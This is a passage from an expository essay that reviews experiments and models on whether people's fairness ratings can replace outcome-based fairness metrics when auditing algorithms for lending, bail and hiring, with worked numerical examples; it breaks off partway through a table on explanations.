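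Wang and colleagues recommend that anyone using feedback to evaluate fairness measure outcome favourability and allow for it. An auditor could do this by comparing approved applicants only with each other, and refused applicants only with each other. This would help, but refusals in the experiment were random, unlike real ones. An applicant who has always paid their debts may know that a refusal was a mistake, and a correction that treats all refused applicants' anger as self-interest would remove some of the evidence the auditor is looking for. Raters with no stake in the decisions avoid the bias but don't have that knowledge.

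### When people have to notice the bias themselves

*People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) reports a University of Toronto experiment that showed participants individual cases instead of a table. 179 Mechanical Turk workers each saw ten loan applicants, one at a time. For each applicant, they read a profile and a prediction of whether the person would repay, guessed whether the prediction was right, and then learned the actual outcome. They rated the prediction's fairness from 1 to 5 after each case, and rated the predictions as a whole at the end.

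Five of the applicants were men and five were women, and four in each group had repaid. Both versions of the predictions contained four mistakes. In the unbiased version, two were about creditworthy men and two about creditworthy women, so the true positive rate was 50% for both sexes. In the biased version, all four were about creditworthy women, so the rate was 100% for men and zero for women. The researchers told some participants that the predictions came from a "credit analyst" and others that they came from a "statistical model".

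Attributing the predictions to a model lowered the overall fairness rating by 0.33 standard deviations. The paper's main text gives no equivalent figure for bias alone, but the biased analyst and the unbiased model got similar ratings. Wrongly assessing every creditworthy woman therefore lowered an analyst's rating about as much as being a model lowered the rating of an unbiased assessor. With about 45 people in each version, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the two ratings. But the gap in true positive rates was as large as possible, so the difference should have been obvious if ratings worked as a substitute for the metric.

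In standard deviations, the effects from the different experiments are roughly comparable:

| What changed | Effect on fairness ratings |
|---|---|
| The rater failed instead of passing (Wang and colleagues) | −0.69 |
| The source was a model instead of an analyst (Mok and colleagues) | −0.33 |
| The description showed unequal error rates (Wang and colleagues) | −0.26 |

Ratings dropped after the first mistake in every version. In the biased version, fairness ratings dropped 0.43 standard deviations more for the model than for the analyst, while in the unbiased version there was no significant difference. It isn't clear whether this means people judge a biased machine more harshly than a biased person, because participants couldn't have identified a pattern of bias from one mistake.

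Some participants noticed the pattern, including one who wrote that the model had never predicted that a woman would repay, whatever her circumstances. But two people who saw the analyst make the same predictions missed this extreme disparity and described the analyst as fair. The paper also quotes six participants who complained of bias, two of whom had seen the unbiased version and so reported a disparity that wasn't there. One of these two thought the model was "most strongly biased regarding gender".

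People seem to notice bias more easily in a system's mistakes than in their causes. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), by Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and Shyam Sundar, reports three experiments with 769 people and a prototype that recognised emotions in faces. In one version, all the happy faces in the training data were white and all the unhappy faces were black, so the system could learn to treat race as a sign of emotion. Researchers asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally, and most noticed no bias, according to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*. Participants generally noticed bias only when the system misread black people's expressions and did well on white people's.

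That kind of mistake is unusually easy to see, because anyone can compare the system's answer with the face. Raters can't tell from a loan file whether a refusal was a mistake, so those who rely on visible errors would have little to react to.

### When the outcomes stay hidden

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, came closer to the conditions of an audit without outcomes. They built a risk tool from the records of 47,141 released defendants and showed its predictions to 304 people on Mechanical Turk. Each participant read 25 short profiles, which included the defendant's race, and estimated the chance that the defendant would be arrested again before trial or fail to appear in court. Participants did not learn whether the defendants had done either. At the end, they rated the tool's accuracy and fairness.

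Each participant saw a different random set of defendants, so the tool's performance varied across participants. Green and Chen compared each participant's fairness rating with the difference between the tool's false positive rates for black and white defendants in that participant's set. They limited the analysis to the 81% of participants whose sets had a false positive rate at least as high for black defendants as for white ones. The ratings were not significantly related to the difference in false positive rates.

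This was a very hard test. A typical set contained about ten black and seven white defendants who went on to meet the terms of their release, and the tool wrongly flagged fewer than two of these 17. One more wrong flag could widen the gap by ten points, and the profiles didn't show which flags were wrong. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether people would notice a large, consistent disparity. But raters in an audit with missing outcomes would have the same difficulty, and adding more raters wouldn't supply the missing information.

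Participants' ratings of the tool's accuracy also had no significant relationship with how accurate it had been on their 25 defendants. Participants who were more confident in their own predictions tended to predict slightly less accurately. Even with the tool's help, participants wrongly rated as high-risk 18.3% of black defendants who met the terms of their release, compared with 9.0% of white defendants who did.

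In a larger experiment, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen had 1,156 people predict whether defendants would break the terms of their release and 732 people predict whether borrowers would default. Each participant judged 40 cases. The researchers presented the tool in five ways, one of which revealed the outcome after every prediction. They asked participants how accurate the tool was but not how fair it was, so the experiment doesn't show whether seeing outcomes changes fairness ratings.

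There were ten comparisons between rated and actual accuracy, covering two subjects (defendants and loans) and five ways of presenting the tool. People did not give higher ratings when the tool had been more accurate in any of the ten, and they gave significantly lower ratings in three. Among people who saw outcomes, rated and actual accuracy were not significantly related for either subject. Seeing outcomes made participants' own predictions worse, partly because many switched to extreme answers such as 0% risk after the first case.

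The tool's accuracy again varied only by chance between sets, so people might still notice if one tool were much less accurate than another. The Toronto experiment suggests that they notice glaring mistakes, since ratings fell as soon as participants saw one. But judging fairness by equalized odds is probably harder than judging accuracy, because a rater has to remember both how many mistakes there were and whom each one affected.

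A more recent experiment varied the size of a bias that people could see without outcome data. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), participants screened applicants for 16 occupations with the help of AI recommendations. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that 528 people chose between equally qualified white, black, Hispanic and Asian men, and that the researchers simulated different levels of racial bias in the recommendations. Participants picked white and non-white applicants at equal rates with no AI or neutral AI, but their choices mirrored the AI's biases when it was biased. This suggests that many participants either missed the bias or didn't act on it. Their choices can't show which, and someone who followed a recommendation might still have rated it unfair.

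## Do raters disagree, and do they share the prejudices an audit looks for?

An average fairness rating depends on who supplies it. Raters can disagree about a lender because they hold different values. Some want it to treat everyone alike, while others want it to give priority to groups that banks used to turn away. Raters can also agree because most of them are prejudiced against the same group. People whom lenders have always refused may come to expect refusal and stop calling it unfair. Disagreement over values shows up as a spread in the ratings, but shared prejudice or lowered expectations can make an unfair lender look acceptable to everyone.

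### Where values divide raters

*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* reports two American experiments, in which 598 people judged a hiring algorithm and 595 judged a bail algorithm. Some participants read that, among people with similar qualifications or criminal records, the algorithm favoured members of groups that had faced discrimination ("affirmative"). Others read that it favoured historically privileged groups ("discriminatory") or treated all groups equally ("fair"), and a control group read nothing about whom it favoured. Participants rated the algorithm's fairness from 0 to 6 without seeing the researchers' labels.

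| Difference in average fairness rating | Hiring | Bail |
|---|---|---|
| Fair minus discriminatory | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Fair minus affirmative | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Affirmative minus discriminatory | 0.9 | 0.2 (not significant) |

People of different races and political views agreed that the discriminatory algorithm was unfair, and a two-point gap is large on this kind of scale. But the researchers had told them whom the algorithm favoured, which an auditor with missing outcome data usually can't do.

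People disagreed about the affirmative algorithms. In hiring, more liberal participants trusted and supported the affirmative algorithm more. Political leaning had no significant relationship with that algorithm's fairness rating taken alone. However, the gap between its rating and the discriminatory algorithm's widened by 0.42 points for each step towards "liberal" on a five-point scale, partly because liberals rated the discriminatory one as less fair. The paper concludes that conservatives found the two algorithms equally unfair, which goes further than these results.

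In the bail experiment, non-white participants rated the affirmative algorithm 0.79 points fairer than white participants did. Ratings of the other bail algorithms and of all the hiring algorithms did not differ significantly by race. The researchers suggest that Americans associate injustice in criminal justice mainly with race, whereas debates about hiring also involve gender and sexual orientation.

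Some of this disagreement may be about facts. The descriptions named no groups, so participants had to decide who had faced discrimination. When the researchers asked which groups came to mind as marginalised, 82% of participants mentioned racial groups. Liberals were more likely to mention them than conservatives, and in the bail experiment, white participants were less likely to than others. Two people who rated the same algorithm differently may therefore have been imagining different beneficiaries. An auditor could avoid this by naming the groups, but people would still disagree about whether past discrimination justifies priority now.

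### How the mix of raters changes the average

Suppose white raters give the affirmative bail algorithm an average of 2.00 and non-white raters give it 2.79. The levels are invented, but the difference is the one the experiment found. The average for the whole panel then depends on its composition:

| Share of non-white raters | Panel's average rating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.08 |
| 33% | 2.26 |
| 50% | 2.40 |
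| 80% | 2.63 |

The algorithm releases the same defendants in every row, yet the average rating rises by 0.55 points from the first row to the last. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, which used a scale that also spanned six points, unequal error rates lowered ratings by only 0.40 points. If a different panel rated each court's algorithm, the auditor could easily mistake a difference between the panels for a difference in fairness.

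Having the same people rate both algorithms solves this problem if raters differ only in how generous they are. There is evidence of this pattern. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey in which 329 people in the United States rated how fair it was to use each of eight facts about a defendant in bail decisions. On a seven-point scale, ratings rose by 0.24 points for each step from "very liberal" to "very conservative", or almost a full point between the extremes. But people across the political spectrum ranked the eight facts in nearly the same order, with the current charge and adult record near the top and race at the bottom.

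Using one panel doesn't help when raters rank the systems differently, as they may with affirmative algorithms. Suppose raters who want strictly equal treatment give lender X a 5 and lender Y a 3, while raters who want priority for excluded groups give X a 3 and Y a 4. X has the higher average if less than two-thirds of the panel wants priority for excluded groups, and Y does if more than two-thirds does. Recruiting more raters would make each average more precise but wouldn't show which mix of raters is right. The auditor has to decide whose views should count, because panels drawn from the general public, the lenders' applicants and the people they refuse could favor different lenders.

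### Experience and position

Balancing a panel by age, sex and race may not be enough. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that only political leaning was significantly related to ratings averaged over the eight facts. Age, education, gender, race, jury service and legal work were not. Their sample was 51% liberal and 25% conservative, even though they had made a special effort to recruit right-leaning people.

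They also found that people who had attended a bail hearing thought it less fair to use juvenile records, by 0.82 points for felonies and 0.70 for misdemeanours, perhaps because they had seen how an old record can affect a hearing. However, only about 48 participants had attended one. Excluding politics, the researchers compared nine traits with eight facts, and three of the 72 comparisons were statistically significant. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce three or four. The two results about juvenile records also concern closely related questions, so they support each other less than two separate findings would. The result is worth following up, but an auditor shouldn't rely on it yet.

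A person's role may matter too. In *The Impact of Features Used by Algorithms on Perceptions of Fairness*, Estornell, Zhang and colleagues compared people who chose a hiring algorithm with people who thought it had judged them. The job was to label dog breeds in photographs. One algorithm used only a person's performance at the task, another added eyesight and age, and a third also added parents' occupation and income. The researchers presented the algorithms that used more information as more accurate. They asked 114 "selectors" to compare two of the algorithms and recommend one. They told 1,404 "workers" that an algorithm had hired or rejected them, but there was no algorithm and the decisions were random.

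Selectors tended to recommend the most accurate algorithm and also judged it the fairest, even though it used parents' income. Workers who got the job were roughly indifferent between the algorithms. Rejected workers who saw the accuracy figures thought the decision was more justified when the algorithm used other information besides performance, but their fairness ratings didn't differ significantly between algorithms.

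The researchers also gave each worker a $1 bonus and asked whether they would share it with the selector who had supposedly chosen the algorithm. Among rejected workers who hadn't seen the accuracy figures, fewer shared the money if the algorithm had used their parents' background, although their survey answers showed no clear preference between algorithms. These workers may have had an objection that didn't show up in their ratings.

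Selectors chose between two algorithms while each worker rated only one, so some of the difference between roles may come from the form of the question. Still, if a lender asked only its managers about fairness, their answers might be based mostly on accuracy.

### When both sexes think lower pay for women is fair

A prejudice that most raters share, such as experts all underestimating the same group, is harder to find than a disagreement. Some of the clearest evidence comes from research on pay. In 2009, about 1,600 residents of Germany judged the earnings of fictional employees for a study published as *Why Should Women Get Less?* (Auspurg, Hinz and Sauer, 2017). The researchers varied each employee's sex and job characteristics, and how much information the description gave, and collected more than 26,000 ratings.

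Respondents rated different employees, so nobody had to say directly that women should earn less than men. Comparing these ratings showed that the fair wage for a woman was on average 92% of that for an otherwise similar man. There was a gap among both male and female respondents.

Suppose an employer's algorithm pays men €4,000 a month and women €3,680 for the same work. Payroll data would show an 8% gap, but a panel with these standards would rate the two salaries as equally fair. If the employer then raised women's pay to €4,000, the panel would tend to see the women as overpaid compared with the men. An audit based on these ratings would therefore miss the original disparity and could count its removal as a new one. Adding women to the panel wouldn't fix this, because they apply a similar discount to women's pay.

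Auspurg and colleagues tested two explanations. One is that women compare themselves mainly with other women, who are also underpaid, and so see low pay as fair. The other is that both sexes associate men with greater competence and so with higher rewards. The results mostly supported the second. Respondents' ideas of fair pay also reflected the pay gaps in their own occupations, so these ideas partly reproduced the inequality that an auditor would want them to judge.

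According to the University of Konstanz's *Fair inequality?*, Hinz thinks respondents had become used to unequal pay. He also says their ratings contradicted the views on equal pay they held before the study. If so, an auditor couldn't screen out biased raters by asking whether they believe in equal pay.

The size of this bias varies, and some studies don't find it. Sauer (2020), in *Gender Bias in Justice Evaluations of Earnings*, describes the earlier evidence as mixed, and several surveys of students found no gap or a slight one in favour of women. Strauss, Brüggemann and Lang (2025), in *Who perceives lower wages for women to be fair?*, asked 5,556 employees of larger German firms to rate the wages of imaginary co-workers. Women tended to judge other women's wages as unfairly low, and were more likely to do so if they had a female supervisor or worked under a collective bargaining agreement.

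That survey shows that an auditor can't correct every panel's ratings by a fixed 8%. It doesn't prove that German attitudes have changed, because it used a different sample from the 2009 survey and based the imaginary wages on each respondent's own pay.

The same kind of bias could affect ratings of algorithms, since those raters also read about a person and judge whether a decision seems fair. These pay studies don't test whether the bias would be as large if people thought a machine had set the wage. An auditor could check for it by copying the method, giving different raters loan files and decisions that are identical except for the applicant's sex. This would reveal a double standard without any repayment records, but it wouldn't reveal a prejudice against something else in the file that is more common among women, such as part-time work.

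### When people come to expect bad treatment

People who have been treated badly for a long time may lower their expectations and complain less. The economist Amartya Sen (2002) described a related problem in *Health: perception versus observation*. Kerala had the longest life expectancy of any Indian state, but its residents reported the most illness. People in Bihar died much younger and reported some of the least. Sen argued that people with little education and poor medical care may take treatable illnesses for a normal part of life. A government that relied on these reports to assign doctors would favor Kerala over Bihar, where the need was greater.

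Sen could see the problem because he had mortality figures to compare with the reports, which an auditor without outcome data does not. Suppose creditworthy applicants rate a lender 4 out of 7 if its approval rate for creditworthy members of their group is what they expected, and one point lower for every ten percentage points it falls short. Group A expects the lender to approve 90% of the group's creditworthy applicants, Group B expects 70%, and the lender approves exactly those shares. Both groups rate it 4, so the ratings don't show the 20-point gap in true positive rates.

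The closest survey evidence is people's ratings of their own pay, and the results are mixed. Strauss and colleagues cite surveys in which women rated their own pay as fairer than men rated theirs, as lowered expectations would predict. They also cite a comparison in which women reported more intense unfairness than men in 15 of the 28 countries studied.

*Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment on algorithms. In it, 716 Americans learned about a hiring algorithm that gave black applicants lower scores than white applicants with similar qualifications. Some participants first read about the long history of racial discrimination in hiring. Reading this history lowered white participants' fairness ratings by 0.2 to 0.4 points on a scale from −3 to 3, depending on the aspect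 of fairness, but raised ratings among participants from racial minorities by 0.3 to 0.4 points.

One possible explanation is that the history lowered the standard by which minority participants judged the algorithm. Lima and colleagues similarly suggest that a reminder of how biased human recruiters have been makes an algorithm look better by comparison. But participants in this study only read two paragraphs, and years of bad treatment may have a different effect. Only 37% of the minority participants were black, so most did not belong to the group that the algorithm disadvantaged. Minority participants also still considered the algorithm unfair, rating the fairness of its results at about −1.2 on average.

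Other findings give the idea little support. In the bail survey, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tested whether women, younger people and non-white people were more or less accepting than others of algorithms that used gender, age and race respectively, and found no support for either. None of these experiments followed people through years of decisions by a biased algorithm, so they can't show whether repeated refusals would eventually make someone stop objecting.

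### What raters may notice

A defender of ratings could reply that disagreement is useful information. An average of 3 on a scale from 0 to 6 might mean that everyone chose 3, or that half the panel chose 0 and the other half chose 6. An auditor who reports the whole distribution, broken down by group, can warn a court that people of different races disagree about whether its bail algorithm is fair. That warning seems useful even if nobody can say which side is right.

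Choosing an outcome-based metric is also a value judgment, as the COMPAS dispute showed. An affirmative bail algorithm that released higher-risk defendants from one group would probably fail equalized odds, whether or not past injustice justified the policy. But a metric keeps the value judgment separate from the measurement. Two auditors with the same records will calculate the same gap in true positive rates even if they disagree about how much it matters. A fairness rating combines a person's values with their guesses about the facts, and the auditor can't easily separate the two.

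The most persuasive reply is that people with experience of discrimination may notice what others miss. Lima and colleagues cite Twitter users who together discovered that the site's image-cropping algorithm favoured white faces over black ones. In the dog-labelling experiment, workers with poor eyesight rated the hiring process about one point lower on a five-point scale than other workers, a bigger gap than the one between hired and rejected workers. Workers with low-income parents rated it about the same as everyone else. Estornell and colleagues had not told workers how the algorithm would use each fact. Workers could easily guess that poor eyesight would count against them in a job labelling photographs, but it was much harder to guess how their parents' income would affect the decision.

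The workers with poor eyesight had good reason to worry about the rule, but hiring was random, so they didn't lose the job because of their eyesight. Experience may help people recognise a rule that could hurt them without showing whether it did. The Twitter users could test their suspicion by posting more pictures and seeing how the site cropped them. Refused borrowers can't test a lender's decision this way, so an auditor should treat their complaints as a reason to look for other evidence of whether the lender was wrong.

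## Do ratings overlook delayed effects and wider patterns?

One criticism of fairness ratings is that even unprejudiced raters can judge only what they see. They see a decision but not its later effects, such as what a loan does to a borrower's finances over the next two years. They also see only a handful of cases, while a disparity between groups is a pattern across thousands. The evidence that raters miss these wider patterns is much stronger than the evidence that they miss delayed effects.

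### How a loan can hurt the borrower

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled what lending does to a group's credit scores one step ahead. An applicant with score x repays with probability ρ(x). Repaying changes the score by c₊, which is positive, and defaulting changes it by c₋, which is negative. The expected change for someone who gets a loan is therefore

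Δ(x) = c₊ × ρ(x) + c₋ × (1 − ρ(x))

Write π(x) for the share of the group with score x, and τ(x) for the share of those people whom the lender approves. The change in the group's average score is

Δμ = the sum over x of π(x) × τ(x) × Δ(x)

The policy does the group "active harm" if Δμ is negative. It does "relative harm" if the group ends up worse off than it would under a lender that only maximised profit, even if the group's average score rises.

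In the researchers' simulations, repaying a loan added 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting took away 150, so a loan raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even when the chance of repayment is 80%. People whose chances lie between two-thirds and 80% would gain on average from a loan that the lender doesn't want to make. As the lender approves more of a group, starting with the best risks, the group's average score rises, then falls, and may end up lower than if nobody had borrowed.

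### A policy that looks fair on the day

Suppose a lender with that 80% threshold has applicants with three levels of risk:

| Chance of repaying | Expected change in score from a loan | Per 100 applicants in group A | Per 100 applicants in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +52.5 | 60 | 20 |
| 70% | +7.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 30% | −82.5 | 20 | 60 |

Left alone, the lender approves only people in the first row, so it approves 60% of group A and 20% of group B. Now suppose it has to satisfy a fairness metric. Only one applicant in twenty belongs to group B, so the cheapest way to comply is to leave group A's approvals unchanged and approve more of group B. The results for every 100 applicants in group B are:

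| Policy | Approved | Repay | Default | Change in group B's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 20 | 18 | 2 | +10.5 |
| Best for group B's scores | 40 | 32 | 8 | +12.0 |
| Equal opportunity | 55 | 36.5 | 18.5 | −0.4 |
| Demographic parity | 60 | 38 | 22 | −4.5 |

Demographic parity approves 60% of each group, including 20 people who have only a 30% chance of repaying, and 14 of them default. It still looks fairest to anyone comparing approval rates on the day of the decision. The policy that is best for group B's scores approves 40% of the group, which would look like discrimination next to group A's 60%.

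Liu and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation based on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of black borrowers. When a default cost ten times as much, it did not, because the lender was more cautious and approved a smaller share of every group. Equal opportunity did not lower the average score in either case, but the researchers prove that it can under other conditions. It can even lead a lender to approve fewer people from the disadvantaged group than the lender would if it were only maximizing profit.

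The model assumes that a refusal does the applicant no harm. Liu and colleagues note that wrongful refusals still show up as a widening gap between groups. In the example, the profit-maximising policy raises group A's average by 31.5 points and group B's by only 10.5. They also explain how to add harm from refusal to the model. In the example, that harm would have to exceed 82.5 points before lending to someone with a 30% chance of repaying was better for them than refusing. It could be that large for someone who needs a car to keep a job, though most of it wouldn't appear in a credit score.

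### Outcome metrics are short-sighted too

An auditor with complete repayment records could make the same mistake as the raters. The equal opportunity policy in the example approves 73% of creditworthy applicants in both groups, so it passes the audit, but it slightly lowers group B's average score. *Performative Prediction* (2023) makes the more general point that standard fairness criteria are usually constraints on a fixed set of data, and enforcing them may not help a disadvantaged group in the long run. Short-sightedness is therefore not a reason to prefer outcome-based metrics to ratings.

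A metric can include later effects if someone records them. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) adds a measure of delayed impact to each person's record and counts a model as fair only if it meets stated conditions on that measure. For a lender, that measure could be each applicant's credit score two years later. But if an auditor doesn't know whether refused applicants would have repaid, they know even less about what those applicants' scores would have been after a loan.

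Delayed effects don't always count against the fairer policy. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) extend the lending model so that applicants return with their new scores and face the same thresholds again. The lender chooses in advance how much weight to give fairness. In the main result, fairness means improving the position of the worst-off group without lowering any group's approval rate.

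The result applies when approving applicants at the lender's break-even point leaves them, on average, less costly to the lender later than refusing them would. In that case, giving fairness little or no weight is never the best choice, because some fairer policy is at least as good for both the lender and the worst-off group, and better for one of them. In the example, lending to group B's applicants with a 70% chance of repaying loses money today, but most of them will repay and come back as better risks.

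Valdrighi and colleagues also show how later data can mislead. A lender that judges itself by the accuracy of its predictions can gain when borrowers default and their finances collapse, because they become easier to classify. An outcome-based fairness metric can mislead in a similar way when a refusal does more damage than a failed acceptance. Suppose a hospital refuses ten patients who would have responded to a treatment, and five of them deteriorate until it would no longer work. At the next review, only five of the ten still count as wrongly refused, so the metric improves because patients got sicker. A rater who remembered the original ten would take better account of this delayed harm than the metric does.

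### Do raters ignore the future?

The lending models show what raters could overlook, but they contain no raters, so they can't show whether people do overlook it. An earlier loan experiment by Saxena and colleagues makes it plausible that they do. Participants thought it fairer to give an applicant with a 40% repayment rate a share of the money than nothing, although with the gains and losses above, a loan would lower that applicant's expected credit score by 60 points. But the question didn't mention credit scores, and participants may have assumed that a smaller loan would be easier to repay. People are also able to think about later effects, since participants in the bail survey by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues could say whether using a piece of information might create a vicious cycle.

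*Understanding Decision Subjects’ Fairness Perceptions and Retention in Repeated Interactions*, by Gemalmaz and Yin, reports two experiments in which participants dealt repeatedly with the same AI lending system and could choose to leave. Overall, fairness ratings and willingness to stay depended on whether the system favoured the participant's own group, rather than on whether it treated the groups equally. Whether participants stayed depended largely on their own chances of getting a loan, while their ratings also reflected how the system treated the other group, though not in a simple way.

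In three later experiments, participants could also invest in improving their qualifications to raise their chances of future approval. Bias in the model did not change their willingness to keep using it or to invest, even when the bias concerned a conspicuous protected attribute. But participants rated the model as less fair when it was biased against their own group, especially if improving was harder for people with low qualifications.

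That last result is some evidence that raters are not short-sighted, because the difficulty of improving affects future decisions more than the present one. The evidence is indirect, since nobody asked participants to predict the model's effects on a whole group. Unlike outside raters, participants had also experienced the decisions of the system they were judging.

Participants in these experiments kept using a model that they rated as unfair. This is useful for an auditor to know, because a lender might point to its steady stream of applicants from group B as a sign that they find it fair.

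If people did leave, later surveys would be misleading because they would omit those people's ratings. *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* simulates a loan market in which applicants can see how their peers fare. They may leave after repeated unjust refusals, or when they notice that the bank refuses their group more often. In the simulation, perceived unfairness can drive people away selectively. Suppose ten applicants from one group rate a lender 5 and ten from another rate it 2, for an average of 3.5. If five of the dissatisfied applicants leave, the average rises to 4.0 even though the lender's policy hasn't changed. The later experiments give reason to doubt that bias alone would make people leave, although borrowers with a competing lender nearby might behave differently.

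### Judging a lender by one's acquaintances

A single loan refusal is weak evidence of discrimination. *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026) notes that the evidence for or against discrimination in specific cases is often ambiguous. Someone refused a loan will naturally ask how friends and colleagues fared, but those people aren't a random sample of applicants.

Charpentier (2025), in *Perceived Fairness in Networks*, turns this into a mathematical model. Each person i in a social network has an outcome H(i), which is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. N(i) is the set of people whom i knows. The average outcome among them is

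E(i) = (1/|N(i)|) × the sum of H(j) over everyone j in N(i)

Person i perceives the decision as fair if H(i) is at least as large as E(i). The perceived gap is the share of group A who perceive it as fair minus the share of group B who do. In this version of the model, everyone who is approved is satisfied, and a refused person is satisfied only if all their acquaintances were refused too.

Suppose eight applicants form a chain in which each knows only the people next to them: A1, A2, A3, A4, B1, B2, B3, B4. The only acquaintances from different groups are A4 and B1. Lender X approves A1, A2, A3 and B1, which is 75% of group A and 25% of group B. Lender Y approves A3, A4, B2 and B4, which is half of each group.

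With lender X, A4 is dissatisfied because A3 got a loan, and B2 is dissatisfied because B1 did. But B3 knows only B2 and B4, B4 knows only B3, and none of them got a loan. Both B3 and B4 therefore think the lender is fair. With lender Y, A1 is satisfied for the same reason, but A2, B1 and B3 all know someone who got a loan. The table also shows what happens if people can see further along the chain:

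| How far people can see | Lender X: satisfied in A | Lender X: satisfied in B | Lender Y: satisfied in A | Lender Y: satisfied in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct acquaintances | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Two steps | 75% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Three steps | 75% | 25% | 50% | 50% |

If people see only their direct acquaintances, the lender with a 50-point gap in approval rates seems equally fair to both groups, while the lender with no gap seems unfair to group B. If they see people up to three steps away, their perceptions match the approval rates.

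Lender X could also change perceptions by approving a different person. If it approved B2 instead of B1, the share of satisfied people in group B would fall from 75% to 50%, even though approval rates would stay the same. *Fairness Perception from a Network-Centric Perspective* (2020), which developed an earlier version of this model using a network of peer reviews, warns that someone could exploit the measure to make decisions look fair. It shows that letting people see a larger neighbourhood reduces the problem.

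### What the network does to perceptions

Charpentier proves that perceptions eventually match approval rates in any connected network, as they do in the chain. Once people can see everyone, the share of satisfied people in each group equals the group's approval rate, unless the lender refuses everybody, which leaves nobody to envy.

This depends on people comparing outcomes. In another version of the model, they compare their chances of approval, and seeing everyone's chances can then make a tiny disparity look much larger. If everyone in group A has a 51% chance and everyone in group B has a 50% chance, all of group A is above average and all of group B is below it, so the perceived gap would be 100 percentage points when the real gap is one.

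Another proposition concerns homophily, people's tendency to know others from their own group. If two people from the same group know each other with probability p and two from different groups with probability q, the homophily index is ρ = (p − q)/(p + q). For small values of ρ, the expected perceived gap is roughly

C × ρ × [(μ_A − μ_B) − (n_A − n_B)]

Here μ is a group's average chance of approval, n is the average chance among its members' acquaintances, and C is a positive constant. Charpentier concludes that homophily amplifies perceived unfairness even under demographic parity.

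Under parity, however, μ_A equals μ_B, so the formula gives a gap only if one group's acquaintances do better than the other's. When the groups have equal chances, homophily alone doesn't produce that difference. Another factor must also be present, such as well-connected people being more likely to get loans.

In Charpentier's simulations with 400 people, the perceived gap grew with homophily at low and moderate levels, but it could shrink at high levels because people rarely saw anyone from the other group. The shrinking may worry an auditor more, since the groups that a lender has shut out may also be the most segregated. Group A's chances averaged about 23 points higher than group B's in these simulations, so they don't show what happens under parity.

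Popular people distort perceptions too. Count every observation of one acquaintance by another equally, and write d for the number of people someone knows and h for their chance of approval. The average chance that people observe then exceeds the true average by

Cov(d, h) / average d

The covariance Cov(d, h) is positive when well-connected people have better chances. Suppose only one of eight applicants gets a loan, and she knows the other seven, who know nobody else. The approval rate is 12.5%, but half of the applicants' observations of each other are of someone with a loan. Each of the seven refused applicants sees an approval rate of 100%.

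When people's acquaintances overlap more, they see more similar averages and their perceptions vary less. Charpentier proves this only for cases in which overlap blends everyone's averages together, which comes close to assuming the result. The model hasn't been tested on people, who also get information from newspapers and may care whether a friend was a better credit risk. It does make it plausible that ratings overlook wider patterns, and a survey that also asked respondents whom they knew could test this.

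Experiments in which people saw individual decisions provide more direct evidence. Some participants in the Toronto study didn't notice that the predictions were wrong for every creditworthy woman.

### Would showing raters more help?

None of these experiments gave raters a forecast, such as the table of score changes for group B, so we can't tell from them whether forecasts would make ratings less short-sighted. An auditor could test this by showing half the panel only the approval rates, showing the other half the expected score changes as well, and comparing their ratings.

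The forecast would also have to be right. In the example, demographic parity lowers group B's average score because the weakest applicants have a 30% chance of repaying. If their real chance were above 40%, the same policy would raise the average. A lender that has never approved such people doesn't know their real chance of repaying. Liu and colleagues show that when a lender underestimates a disadvantaged group, fairness criteria are more likely to help that group than the lender would predict. An auditor who showed raters a single forecast could therefore lead them to reject a policy that would have helped group B. Showing the results for a range of repayment rates would be safer.

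The experiments that displayed error rates found that aggregate figures influence people, but the way an auditor presents those figures also matters. In *A Framing Effect in the Judgment of Discrimination*, Hsee and Li (2022) report that people judge the same decisions differently depending on whether they see who was accepted or who was rejected. The effect appeared among Americans, Asians and Europeans, and for discrimination by gender, race and political orientation. It occurred whether or not the decision-maker was discriminating.

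Hsee and Li attribute this to people overlooking what they could work out for themselves and expecting the groups to be equally represented in whatever list they see. Suppose 150 people from group A and 50 from group B apply for loans, and the lender approves 20% of each. A list of approvals has 30 people from A and 10 from B, which seems to favour A, while a list of refusals has 120 from A and 40 from B, which seems to favour B. An auditor could avoid this by giving raters the number of applicants and the approval rate for each group.

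## Can explanations change ratings without changing decisions?

A lender that approves 90% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 70% in group B has a 20-point gap in approval rates. The lender can publish an explanation of its algorithm, have staff review refusals or open an appeals office, but the gap will not change unless some applicants get different decisions. A rating that replaces the metric should also change only when decisions change, because otherwise the lender could improve its score by rewriting its explanation.

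An accurate explanation can reveal real unfairness, and then it should lower the rating. So a test of fairness ratings can't require that explanations never affect them.

### Appropriate fairness perceptions

In *Appropriate Fairness Perceptions?*, Schoeffer and Kuehl (2021) apply the standard of appropriate fairness perceptions, described earlier, to explanations. They argue that an effective explanation should raise fairness ratings if and only if the system is fair. They object to the common view that explanations should make people feel better about automated decisions, which assumes the decisions are fair.

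Suppose people who get no explanation give both a fair and an unfair lender an average rating of 4.0. Three explanations might then have these effects:

| | Fair lender | Unfair lender |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation 1 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Explanation 2 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Explanation 3 | 5.0 | 4.6 |

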